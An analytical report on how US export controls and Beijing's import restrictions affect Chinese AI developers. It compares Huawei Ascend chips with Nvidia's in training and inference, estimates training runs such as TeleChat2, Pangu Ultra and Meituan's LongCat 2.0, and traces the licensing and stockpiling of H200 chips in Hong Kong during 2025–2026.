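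DeepSeek's policy of publishing its model weights has also helped Huawei. Huawei's engineers could adapt R1 and V4-Pro to Ascend chips without waiting for DeepSeek to do it, and each popular model gave buyers a reason to consider those chips. Hardware controls can do little to prevent this. Once the weights are public, a sanctioned company or a foreign army can use the results of the training run without owning the chips that produced them, though it still needs chips to run the model. DeepSeek was publishing weights before it faced any shortages, so the policy isn't a response to the controls, although they have probably made it more useful.

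The shortage became visible to users of DeepSeek's own service in November 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the company had restricted its chatbot since mid-November, including by limiting the length of documents it would read, because it was moving computing power to training. Limiting document length is an obvious way to save computing power because the model has to process all of the text before it can begin to answer. TecnoAndroid puts the Ascend 950DT at about a third of a Blackwell chip's speed in that work.

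The switch to Huawei may itself have contributed. In 2025, DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips and served many of its users on Ascend, so a big training run took little computing capacity away from those users. If V5 is now training on Ascend, training and serving draw on the same limited supply of Ascend chips. That would also explain why the company worked so hard in late November to get more text out of each Ascend card. No source has confirmed this, and DeepSeek did not respond to the Journal's questions.

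Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, suspended new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October it apologised for limiting usage after an update, K3.1 Pro. Both restrictions followed a launch, which points to a surge in demand. American developers have also capped usage after popular launches, so Moonshot's restrictions don't prove that export controls are working. DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly restricted its chatbot to free computing power for training.

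The effect on research is harder to see from outside and probably matters more. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that their work, especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power. They have an interest in saying so, because a shortage can excuse a late model and help justify a bigger budget. But the three companies have different owners and use different chips, and the complaint is consistent with DeepSeek's decisions to raise money for computing and cut back its chatbot. None of the engineers quantified the delay.

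## Training entirely on Chinese chips

DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips when its first attempt to train on Huawei's failed. A blacklisted developer can't easily do that, and a state-owned one may not be allowed to. Until recently, very few Chinese developers worked without American hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that over 90% of the 130 language models it counted from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained on Chinese hardware alone came out in January 2024.

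### What the blacklist cost iFlytek

Spark V3.5 was probably trained entirely on Chinese chips. Its developer is iFlytek, a voice-recognition company in Hefei whose largest shareholder is the state-owned phone company China Mobile. The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List in October 2019, but according to Caixin Global (2025), the company committed fully to Chinese chips only after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2022. Until then, it could presumably use machines it already had or rent others. In October 2023, iFlytek and Huawei launched a computing platform built on Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, and iFlytek trained Spark V3.5 on it.

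iFlytek's statements about the 910B don't fit together well. At a results briefing in October 2023 it said that the chip had reached the level of Nvidia's A100, as reported by Li, in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches*, the A100 benchmark. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, later gave a much lower figure, which appears in Jiang, in *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*. Liu said that the 910B's training efficiency had risen to 73% of the A800's, from only 25% at the end of the previous year. The A800 is the A100 with slower links, which Nvidia sold in China until the 2023 rule. The likeliest explanation is that the first claim was about peak speed, where the two chips are close, and the second about useful work in a real training run.

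iFlytek needed four Ascends to replace one A800 when each Ascend delivered 25% of an A800's performance, and about 1.4 when each delivered 73%. The hardware didn't change, so the improvement must have come from software and from engineers learning how to use the chip.

Liu estimated that each model still took about three months longer to develop, because iFlytek needed more computing than it would have with Nvidia's chips and mature software. As an executive advertising his company's independence from foreign suppliers, he had reason to keep the estimate low. iFlytek also planned to spend $330 million from a share sale on renting Chinese computing power. That is about twelve times its profit for a recent year, which Caixin Global puts at 188 million yuan, excluding one-off items. A developer with Nvidia chips would also have paid for computing, so only part of this spending is due to the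 blacklist.

In April 2025 iFlytek claimed that X1, a reasoning model it had trained entirely on Huawei's hardware, matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in overall performance (The Star, *No need for Nvidia*, 2025).

Zhipu's case is less clear. The US added it to the Entity List in January 2025, and a year later Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, on Huawei servers from start to finish. GLM-Image is far smaller than Zhipu's language models, so it doesn't show that the company could pre-train one of those on Huawei's Ascend chips. When Zhipu released its large GLM-5 model in February 2026, it named several Chinese suppliers of chips for inference. The listing didn't take away any Nvidia machines Zhipu already owned, so it doesn't show which chips Zhipu trains on.

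### China Telecom and Huawei

The best evidence comes from China Telecom, a state-owned operator that publishes detailed accounts of its TeleChat models. It trained the first TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the company moved to a cluster of about 8,000 Ascend chips in Shanghai for the next generation. The only reason the paper gives for the change is the need for more computing power.

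The largest TeleChat2 model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 115 billion parameters for every token. China Telecom trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek's V3. Utilisation fell only slightly as the cluster grew, from 36.3% on 512 chips to 34.1% on 6,144. If the chip's peak is about 320 trillion operations per second, a commonly quoted figure for the 910B, the run would have taken about four months on 6,144 chips.

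Like DeepSeek, China Telecom split the model into stages on different chips and passed small batches of text through them. It limited each training step to a few million tokens, because very large steps can make a model learn worse. With this limit, each group of chips in a bigger cluster gets fewer batches per step and spends more of its time waiting for the first batch to arrive and the last to finish. To keep utilisation steady, the engineers reduced this waiting by giving each chip several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block.

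Wang and colleagues also list 184 hardware failures during pre-training. Optical modules, which connect the chips' network cables, caused 36 and high-bandwidth memory 33. The reported average time between failures of core hardware was four days, but 184 failures at that rate would take two years, so the average must leave out many of the failures or the early part of the run. The longest uninterrupted stretch of training was 12 days. The engineers complained that without good diagnostic tools, they had trouble reading error codes and finding the machine where a fault had started.

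The finished models were decent. On MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, TeleChat2.5 scored 87.0 against 90.2 for V3, and the reasoning model T1 scored 94.0 against 97.2 for R1. China Telecom used at least twice as much computation as DeepSeek, probably mainly because of its models' dense design. V3 has nearly six times as many parameters as TeleChat2.5 but uses only a third as many per token.

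China Telecom's next series, TeleChat3, uses a mixture-of-experts design with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes some of the problems the team had to solve on Ascend chips. The chips have a power-saving mode that lowers their clock speed when operations are very short. Mixture-of-experts models produce many short operations as they send tokens to their experts and back, so the chips kept slowing down during training. A firmware change sped up jobs on 4,096 chips by 25–30%. A model's training error also developed differently on two kinds of hardware, which the team traced to a difference in how the software applied one routine correction to the parameters.

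An experienced Nvidia customer would rarely have to find such faults itself. China Telecom had help from Huawei, which employs 17 of the TeleChat3 report's authors. The report is therefore a less independent test of the chips, and it omits the number of training tokens and the chip utilisation. It is also unclear how many developers Huawei can support this closely. DeepSeek had Huawei's engineers on site for R2 but reportedly still failed to train the model on Huawei's chips.

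Huawei, itself blacklisted, trains its Pangu models on its own chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% to 50% utilisation and the same peak speed as above, the run would have taken three to five months. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% utilisation on about 6,000 chips for a later mixture-of-experts model.

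| Model | Chips | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| TeleChat2-115B | up to about 8,000 Ascend | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| LongCat 2.0 | over 50,000 Chinese, model undisclosed | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

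### Checking Meituan's LongCat 2.0

Meituan, a private company best known for food delivery, is not state-backed, but its LongCat 2.0 is relevant because it was trained on the largest cluster of Chinese chips that any developer has disclosed using for a single model. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model fully trained on Chinese-made chips. It is the largest by parameter count, at 1.6 trillion, but Huawei had used about the same amount of computation in a training run more than a year earlier.

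Meituan has disclosed the number of parameters, the active parameters per token and the number of training tokens. Its launch statement, quoted in The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*, refers to "a 50,000-chip domestic compute cluster". The size of the run follows from these figures:

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

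The rest comes from outsiders. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took 1.7 million accelerator-days, which gives

1.7 million ÷ 50,000 = 34 days

The estimate assumes 30% utilisation, a figure taken from Pangu Ultra MoE, and that the cluster made progress 40% to 75% of the time. At 40%, the run would have taken seven to nine weeks, depending on the chip's peak speed. The browser company Tabbit's summary of Meituan's technical blog, *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), puts the training time at "more than a month", which fits the estimate.

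An early version of the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* mentions "millions of accelerator-hours". Taken literally, this is too low, because a run of 5 million hours would have required each chip to perform about 560 trillion useful operations per second, well above what DeepSeek got from its H800s. The outside estimate of 1.7 million accelerator-days equals about 41 million hours. At that length, each chip would have performed about 68 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of the rate of DeepSeek's H800s, which did much of their arithmetic at 8 bits.

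Meituan hasn't named the chip, but it has said that memory was the main bottleneck and that each chip had less than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham therefore suggest the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, and rule out the 910C, which has 128. According to xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, many Chinese commentators think it was the 910C. That could still fit Meituan's description, because a 910C consists of two pieces of silicon with 64 gigabytes each, and Meituan may have counted each piece as a chip. If so, the cluster had about 25,000 910Cs. Meituan's groups of up to 48 machines also match Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 910Cs, eight to a machine.

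Meituan reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during the run, but nobody outside the company can check this. Meituan also claims that LongCat 2.0 performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The independent tests that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model.

### Fitting the model into small memory

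LongCat 2.0 has as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so training it also takes about 26 terabytes of memory. Holding that much data requires at least 400 chips with 64 gigabytes each, and the intermediate results for the text being processed need additional memory. A large cluster also works on many batches at once, and in the simplest arrangement each group of chips holds its own full copy of the 26 terabytes.

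Most of the 26 terabytes is bookkeeping data rather than parameters. According to Tabbit, Meituan divided this data among the groups so that each stored only a share. It also discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. If a chip was still about to run out of memory, the software automatically moved data elsewhere.

Some of the savings came from the model's design. LongCat 2.0 has "zero-computation experts", which return a token unchanged. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* explains that the model sends trivial tokens, such as punctuation and spaces, to these experts. The number of active parameters therefore varies between 33 and 56 billion, and a control mechanism keeps the average on target. Meituan also sent padding, the blank tokens that fill up a batch, to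 these experts so that it took up no space on the chips that held real experts.

LongCat 2.0 also has a 135-billion-parameter table of common sequences of up to five tokens, which made the memory problem worse. Looking up a sequence requires almost no arithmetic, but at 16 bytes per parameter, training the table takes over 2 terabytes of memory. Meituan had to develop a separate method for spreading the table across the cluster, in addition to the five ways it already divided the work. It probably would not have included the table if limited memory had been its main concern. Meituan took the table from an earlier, smaller model and presumably kept it because it improved results with little computation.

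### How many Ascends replace one Nvidia chip

The answer depends on the task. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's GB300, which contains the B300:

| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed (950DT) | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic in the same number format (950DT) | about 5 |
| Inference | about 3 to 5 |
| Large-scale training (910C or 950DT) | about 8 to 10 |

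The inference ratio compares a measured figure for Nvidia's GB300 with a modelled one for the Ascend. In a public test, a rack of 72 GB300 chips processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. DeepSeek's reported Ascend fleet would process an estimated 0.19 to 0.3 billion per chip per day running V4-Pro. By this comparison, a GB300 processes 3.7 to 5.7 times as many tokens as an Ascend, or 2.5 times as many if the Ascend runs at its theoretical maximum. The test used shorter prompts and software written for Nvidia's chips, both of which raise the ratio. Better Ascend software, such as the software DeepSeek published in December 2026, would lower it.

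The estimate for training starts from the five-to-one gap in arithmetic and adjusts for Huawei's lower utilisation and greater lost time. If Nvidia's chips reach 40% utilisation and run 90% of the time, while Huawei's reach 30% and make progress 60–75% of the time, the gap grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2, to between 8 and 10 to one. The figures for Nvidia are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on reliability. If the Ascends also made progress 90% of the time, the ratio would fall to about 6.7. China Telecom's reported uptime of over 99% in most weeks suggests that this is possible, although a cluster can be up without making progress.

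Both ratios also use the GB300 as the point of comparison, and Chinese developers can't legally buy it. Huawei's chips look much better compared with the H800 or the A800, so a ratio of 8 to 10 describes the handicap against American competitors but overstates what a Chinese developer loses by replacing the Nvidia chips it already has.

A model's calculations can also be poorly suited to Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's hardware, notes that sparse attention, which lets a model look at only part of a long text, makes calculations irregular. Ascend is best at doing the same operation on many numbers at once. Mixture-of-experts models add constant traffic between chips. The designs that save the most arithmetic are therefore among the hardest to run well on Ascend, which may be why China Telecom and Huawei both started with dense models.

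### How many chips China can make

A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if it can get enough. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. A cluster the size of Meituan's would have taken a quarter of Huawei's production that year.

Output is low partly because the controls also cover the machines that make chips. The most advanced factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC, the partly state-owned manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes up machine time and adds a chance of defects, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from the same factory. The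 US government also restricts many American tools that SMIC would need to expand.

Memory is the other bottleneck. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and since December 2024 they have needed a US licence to sell it to China. Huawei stockpiled it before then and has announced its own memory for the Ascend 950 series. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has plenty of money. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that its shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026 and that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. But money can't quickly provide the equipment and experience needed to stack memory chips reliably.

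Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. At the ratios above, these would equal 60,000 to 75,000 GB300s for training, or 120,000 to 200,000 for inference. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China, estimated in December 2025 that the chips American companies make in 2026 would provide 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China's if no American chips went to China. The range depends on whether Nvidia's newest chips are rated at 8-bit or 4-bit precision, and the lower end is the better guide to training.

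Among other Chinese suppliers, Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and smaller firms such as Iluvatar CoreX delivered tens of thousands. These chips use different software, interconnects and number formats from Ascends, so a developer can't easily combine them with Ascends in a single training run. But it can run experiments and inference on them and keep its Ascends for pre-training.

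Scarcity also means a developer may not get the chips it is willing to pay for. DeepSeek reportedly got its 16,000 Ascends as an allocation, which suggests Huawei was rationing them. The allocation was a third the size of Meituan's cluster.

### Design and size

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the controls may increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models rather than whether they can build them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that a chip shortage probably prompted many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have published.

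There is some direct evidence that Chinese chips affect model design. Huawei chose the dimensions of Pangu Ultra MoE by simulating how different versions would run on Ascend. China Telecom gave TeleChat3 fewer and wider layers so that its chips would sit idle less often. But the most visible features of these models are not unique to Chinese hardware. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token. xyzlabs notes that DeepSeek's V4-Pro also has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion, and DeepSeek probably pre-trained it on Nvidia chips. The two developers most likely chose such similar sizes because they give good results for the money. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) shows that Meituan was already using zero-computation experts in its previous generation of models. The Chinese chips seem to have affected mostly the underlying engineering, such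 as how Meituan divided the model among its machines.

The other half of the conclusion, that developers can build the models anyway, is well supported for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, since Huawei and Meituan have each reported completing one. But developers rarely publish their failures, and R2's failure became known only because people spoke to a newspaper. The published runs therefore make the chips look more reliable than they are.

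A larger run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which the United States government once required developers to report their training, would take Meituan's cluster 340 days. To finish in 34 days, a developer would need 500,000 chips of the same class. If one 910C is equivalent to two of these chips, the developer would need 250,000 910Cs, or over 40% of Huawei's planned output for 2026.

Developers may not need runs that large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a much stronger model than LongCat 2.0, yet Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that its pre-training took only a little over twice as much computation, assuming both models used the same number of tokens. They calculate that this pre-training would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs (range 33 to 146) and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. Because the final run uses only a fraction of a development programme's total computing, they expect the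 whole programme to need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips for much of a year. A state that decides which developers get chips could supply one or two such programmes, but would find it much harder to supply every Chinese company that now wants to train a leading model, especially while the same factories must also make the chips needed to run models for users.

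## China's refusal of Nvidia chips that Washington would license

Despite this shortage of domestic chips, the Chinese government has, for most of the time since the summer of 2025, kept out Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to license. In November 2026, about 600,000 of them were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong while developers on the mainland rationed their users' access.

### The H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D

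In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip was within the limits of the 2023 export rule. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and parts it could no longer use. In July, after lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences. In August the company agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

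Chinese officials objected almost at once. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location, and claims that Nvidia already knew how to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such back door.

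Regulators then called in Tencent and ByteDance to ask why they were buying H20s and to raise concerns about information security, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. Nvidia told Samsung, which supplied the H20's memory, and Amkor, which packaged the chip, to suspend work on it.

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, to comply with the April restrictions. It uses ordinary graphics memory, which is about a third as fast as the H20's. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. The loss was probably small, because several large companies had already decided not to buy it. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* notes that buyers considered such cut-down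 chips expensive for their performance.

By early October, customs officers were inspecting data-centre hardware at major ports. They first looked for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds, and later for all advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. Tom's Hardware also describes the September instruction as a halt to H20 orders, so it may have covered more than the RTX Pro 6000D.

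### How officials compared the chips

The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, also reported how regulators had justified the September order. They had asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to compare their chips with the ones Nvidia could sell in China, and had concluded that the Chinese chips matched or surpassed Nvidia's. Officials have never published the comparison, so outsiders don't know which chips or tests it covered.

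All four companies stood to gain from a favourable answer. Huawei and Cambricon sell accelerators, and a ban on Nvidia's would push its customers towards them. Alibaba and Baidu had mixed interests because they design chips but also buy Nvidia's in large numbers. They could praise their own chips to the regulator and still hope to keep buying Nvidia's. The newspaper's account doesn't mention any developer that had tried to train a large model on Chinese chips and had no chips to sell. DeepSeek would have been the obvious one to ask, as reports of its failed R2 runs had appeared a month earlier.

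Reuters reported in early September 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's H20 chips despite official discouragement, and were asking Nvidia to confirm that it would fill their orders. Their demand is decent evidence that the H20 was worth having, but not that it was better than the alternatives, because these companies had years of software written for Nvidia hardware. A customer without that software might have chosen differently.

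The manufacturers' specifications show where the officials' claim could have been true. The figure below for the 910C is based on an assumed speed of about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 | 6,000 |

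The 910C has five times the H20's arithmetic power, which on paper makes it much better for training and for processing long prompts. Even if a 910C reached only 30% utilisation and an H20 reached 40%, the 910C would do 3.8 times as much useful arithmetic. The H20 is better at generating text because its memory is 25% faster. The 910C would probably beat the RTX Pro 6000D at generation too, because the 6000D's memory is slow.

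The officials may have been right about the chips they compared, but the H20 was never a good training chip. Outperforming it doesn't show that a Chinese chip can replace the H800s and similar chips on which developers trained their models. Peak figures also leave out software problems and breakdowns, which are the most likely reasons for DeepSeek's failure with R2.

The comparison also didn't show whether China would have enough chips. Huawei produced roughly 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than a third of the number of chips Nvidia had legally delivered to China the year before. Banning a chip that is no better than the local one still reduces total supply unless local factories can make up the difference.

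### Why Washington offered the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the money going to the US government. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had apparently concluded that selling the H200 while withholding the newer Blackwell chips could slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency without giving up the American lead.

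The decision also relied on a generous view of Huawei's chip performance and output. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The committee disputed the comparison. CloudMatrix contains 384 Ascend 910Cs and the NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell chips, so even if the systems performed equally, each Nvidia chip would match more than five of Huawei's. The officials had also reportedly expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, several times what the company reportedly planned.

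Officials in Washington and Beijing therefore seem to have overrated Huawei's position, or at least to have found it useful to do so. American officials used Huawei's supposed strength to argue for selling Nvidia's chips to China, while Chinese officials used it to argue against buying them.

### The licensing rule of January 2026

The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It didn't remove the licence requirement. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips that have

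- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Both limits lie just above AMD's MI325X, the H200's nearest American rival, so both chips qualify under the rule but Blackwell does not. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20.

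The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but a shipment sent directly to China would still face a presumption of denial, as would a shipment to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. To qualify, the chips have to go to the United States first, where the government collects its 25% as an import duty. An independent, US-headquartered laboratory also checks their specifications there, and may do so by testing a sample it chooses from each batch.

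The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers for use in the United States. For a single model this is the same as counting chips, so if American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. This limit is more generous than it sounds, because the American total includes all shipments from the model's first US sale to the date of the application. A chip with years of American sales therefore has a higher ceiling than a new one. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.

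The licences also restrict how the chips are used. Military users may not have them or rent time on them, and the exporter must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other countries. If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence, unless the Bureau authorises it. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop it from training an open model on licensed H200s without that authorisation. It is unclear how the Bureau could detect a breach, or whether it has ever tried to apply the condition to published weights.

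### Beijing's changing instructions

The Chinese government already had the companies' estimates of their needs. After Trump's announcement, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the industry ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted and for what. They discussed tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips.

In January 2026, Chinese customs told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies to buy the chips "only when necessary", according to Liberal.gr's *Η Κίνα ενέκρινε τις αγορές των τσιπ H200 της Nvidia*, a Greek version of a Reuters report. Later that month, during a visit by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, the government allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s. Chinese companies had ordered over two million by then. But one source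 said the conditions were so restrictive that customers weren't turning their approvals into orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*.

Another apparent breakthrough came in March, when Huang announced purchase orders from many Chinese companies and an unnamed source attributed them to new licences from Beijing (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026, *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales*). A source at a Chinese company knew only that Nvidia had invited orders. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

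The instructions became more specific that month. According to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

The first sizeable deliveries arrived in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. The planning agency still had to approve every purchase. It wanted the companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity for them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains. Eight H200s in a server draw about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 would need

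600,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 750 megawatts

Hong Kong's 47 data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, and a new cluster there isn't due to open until 2029, so a company allowed to keep its chips in Hong Kong could hardly use them.

### Licensed, shipped, admitted and in use

Public arguments about these sales often treat a licence as if it were a delivery. The difference is large.

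| Stage | Reported quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from Washington | 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Licensed by Washington | more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia under licence | $2.4 billion of H200s and related products | quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Held in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | early November 2026 |
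| Admitted to the mainland | about 10,000 H200s for each of several companies | summer and autumn 2026 |
| In use | no public figure | |

The licence figures are the most reliable because they come from government records. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them under a power in the export control law, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables date from 11 May and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each got approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent got approval for another 75,000 AMD chips each.

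After the release, Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The four that the committee highlighted (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) account for 272,000 chips, or 31%. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements. Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself bar a company from receiving chips under the export rules, so both statements can be correct.

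Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter would equal about 90,000 H200s at $27,000 each, roughly the price Reuters reported before sales began. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who put the number in Hong Kong at 600,000. If the quarter's sales had covered all of those, the price would have been only $4,000 a chip, so either most of the stock was unsold or the estimate is much too high. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, but Hong Kong has its own customs, so a chip there counts as exported to China in American records without having entered the mainland.

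The number of chips China has admitted is also uncertain. One person told Reuters that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and three people mentioned small extra quantities that arrived through intermediaries. If "several" means four or five, official imports came to 40,000 or 50,000 chips, around 5% of what Washington had licensed by May. Some of these may not be running yet, since companies need time to install servers and connect them into a cluster.

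### What the import limit does to a training run

An allowance of 10,000 H200s is small for a company like ByteDance but quite enough for a large training run. At 40% utilisation, running 90% of the time, they would perform

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 0.9 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day

Under Beijing's limit, these companies could complete a run the size of LongCat 2.0, about 10²⁵ FLOP, in roughly a month, with a fifth as many chips as Meituan used. With all 75,000 Nvidia chips allowed by its American licence, a company could complete a run ten times as large in about six weeks, if utilisation stayed as high in the bigger cluster. Beijing's limit therefore still lets these companies train the kind of models they already make, but it makes the next size up much harder to train unless they use older Nvidia chips, rent computing power abroad or switch to Ascend chips.

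The official preference for Chinese chips in inference similarly leaves the scarce Nvidia machines for training and puts the growing load from users on domestic hardware, which DeepSeek's engineers have shown can handle it. A company short of H200s would probably have divided the work this way on its own, but one with plenty would have used them for both.

Demand has grown much stronger since 2025. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, mainly for inference. It costs about $11,400 and performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which large companies had mostly ignored the year before, according to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia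 chip orders*. The orders may exaggerate demand, because Nvidia had told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they requested, and customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they want. Server prices are better evidence of demand because buyers have to pay them.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

China's refusal looks most like a misjudgement in September 2025, when officials asked domestic chipmakers whether their chips were good and acted on the answer, although the chipmakers had a commercial interest in saying yes. The officials may have heard little about failed training runs, or may have assumed that chips matching Nvidia's H20 also matched its more powerful chips.

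China's refusal in 2026 is much harder to explain by a belief that Huawei's chips were equal to Nvidia's. By then officials had met the biggest buyers and asked what they needed. Huawei's chips still lagged well behind the H200, and the July instructions suggest that officials knew this, because they favoured domestic chips for inference but made an exception for Nvidia chips in training, where Huawei is weakest.

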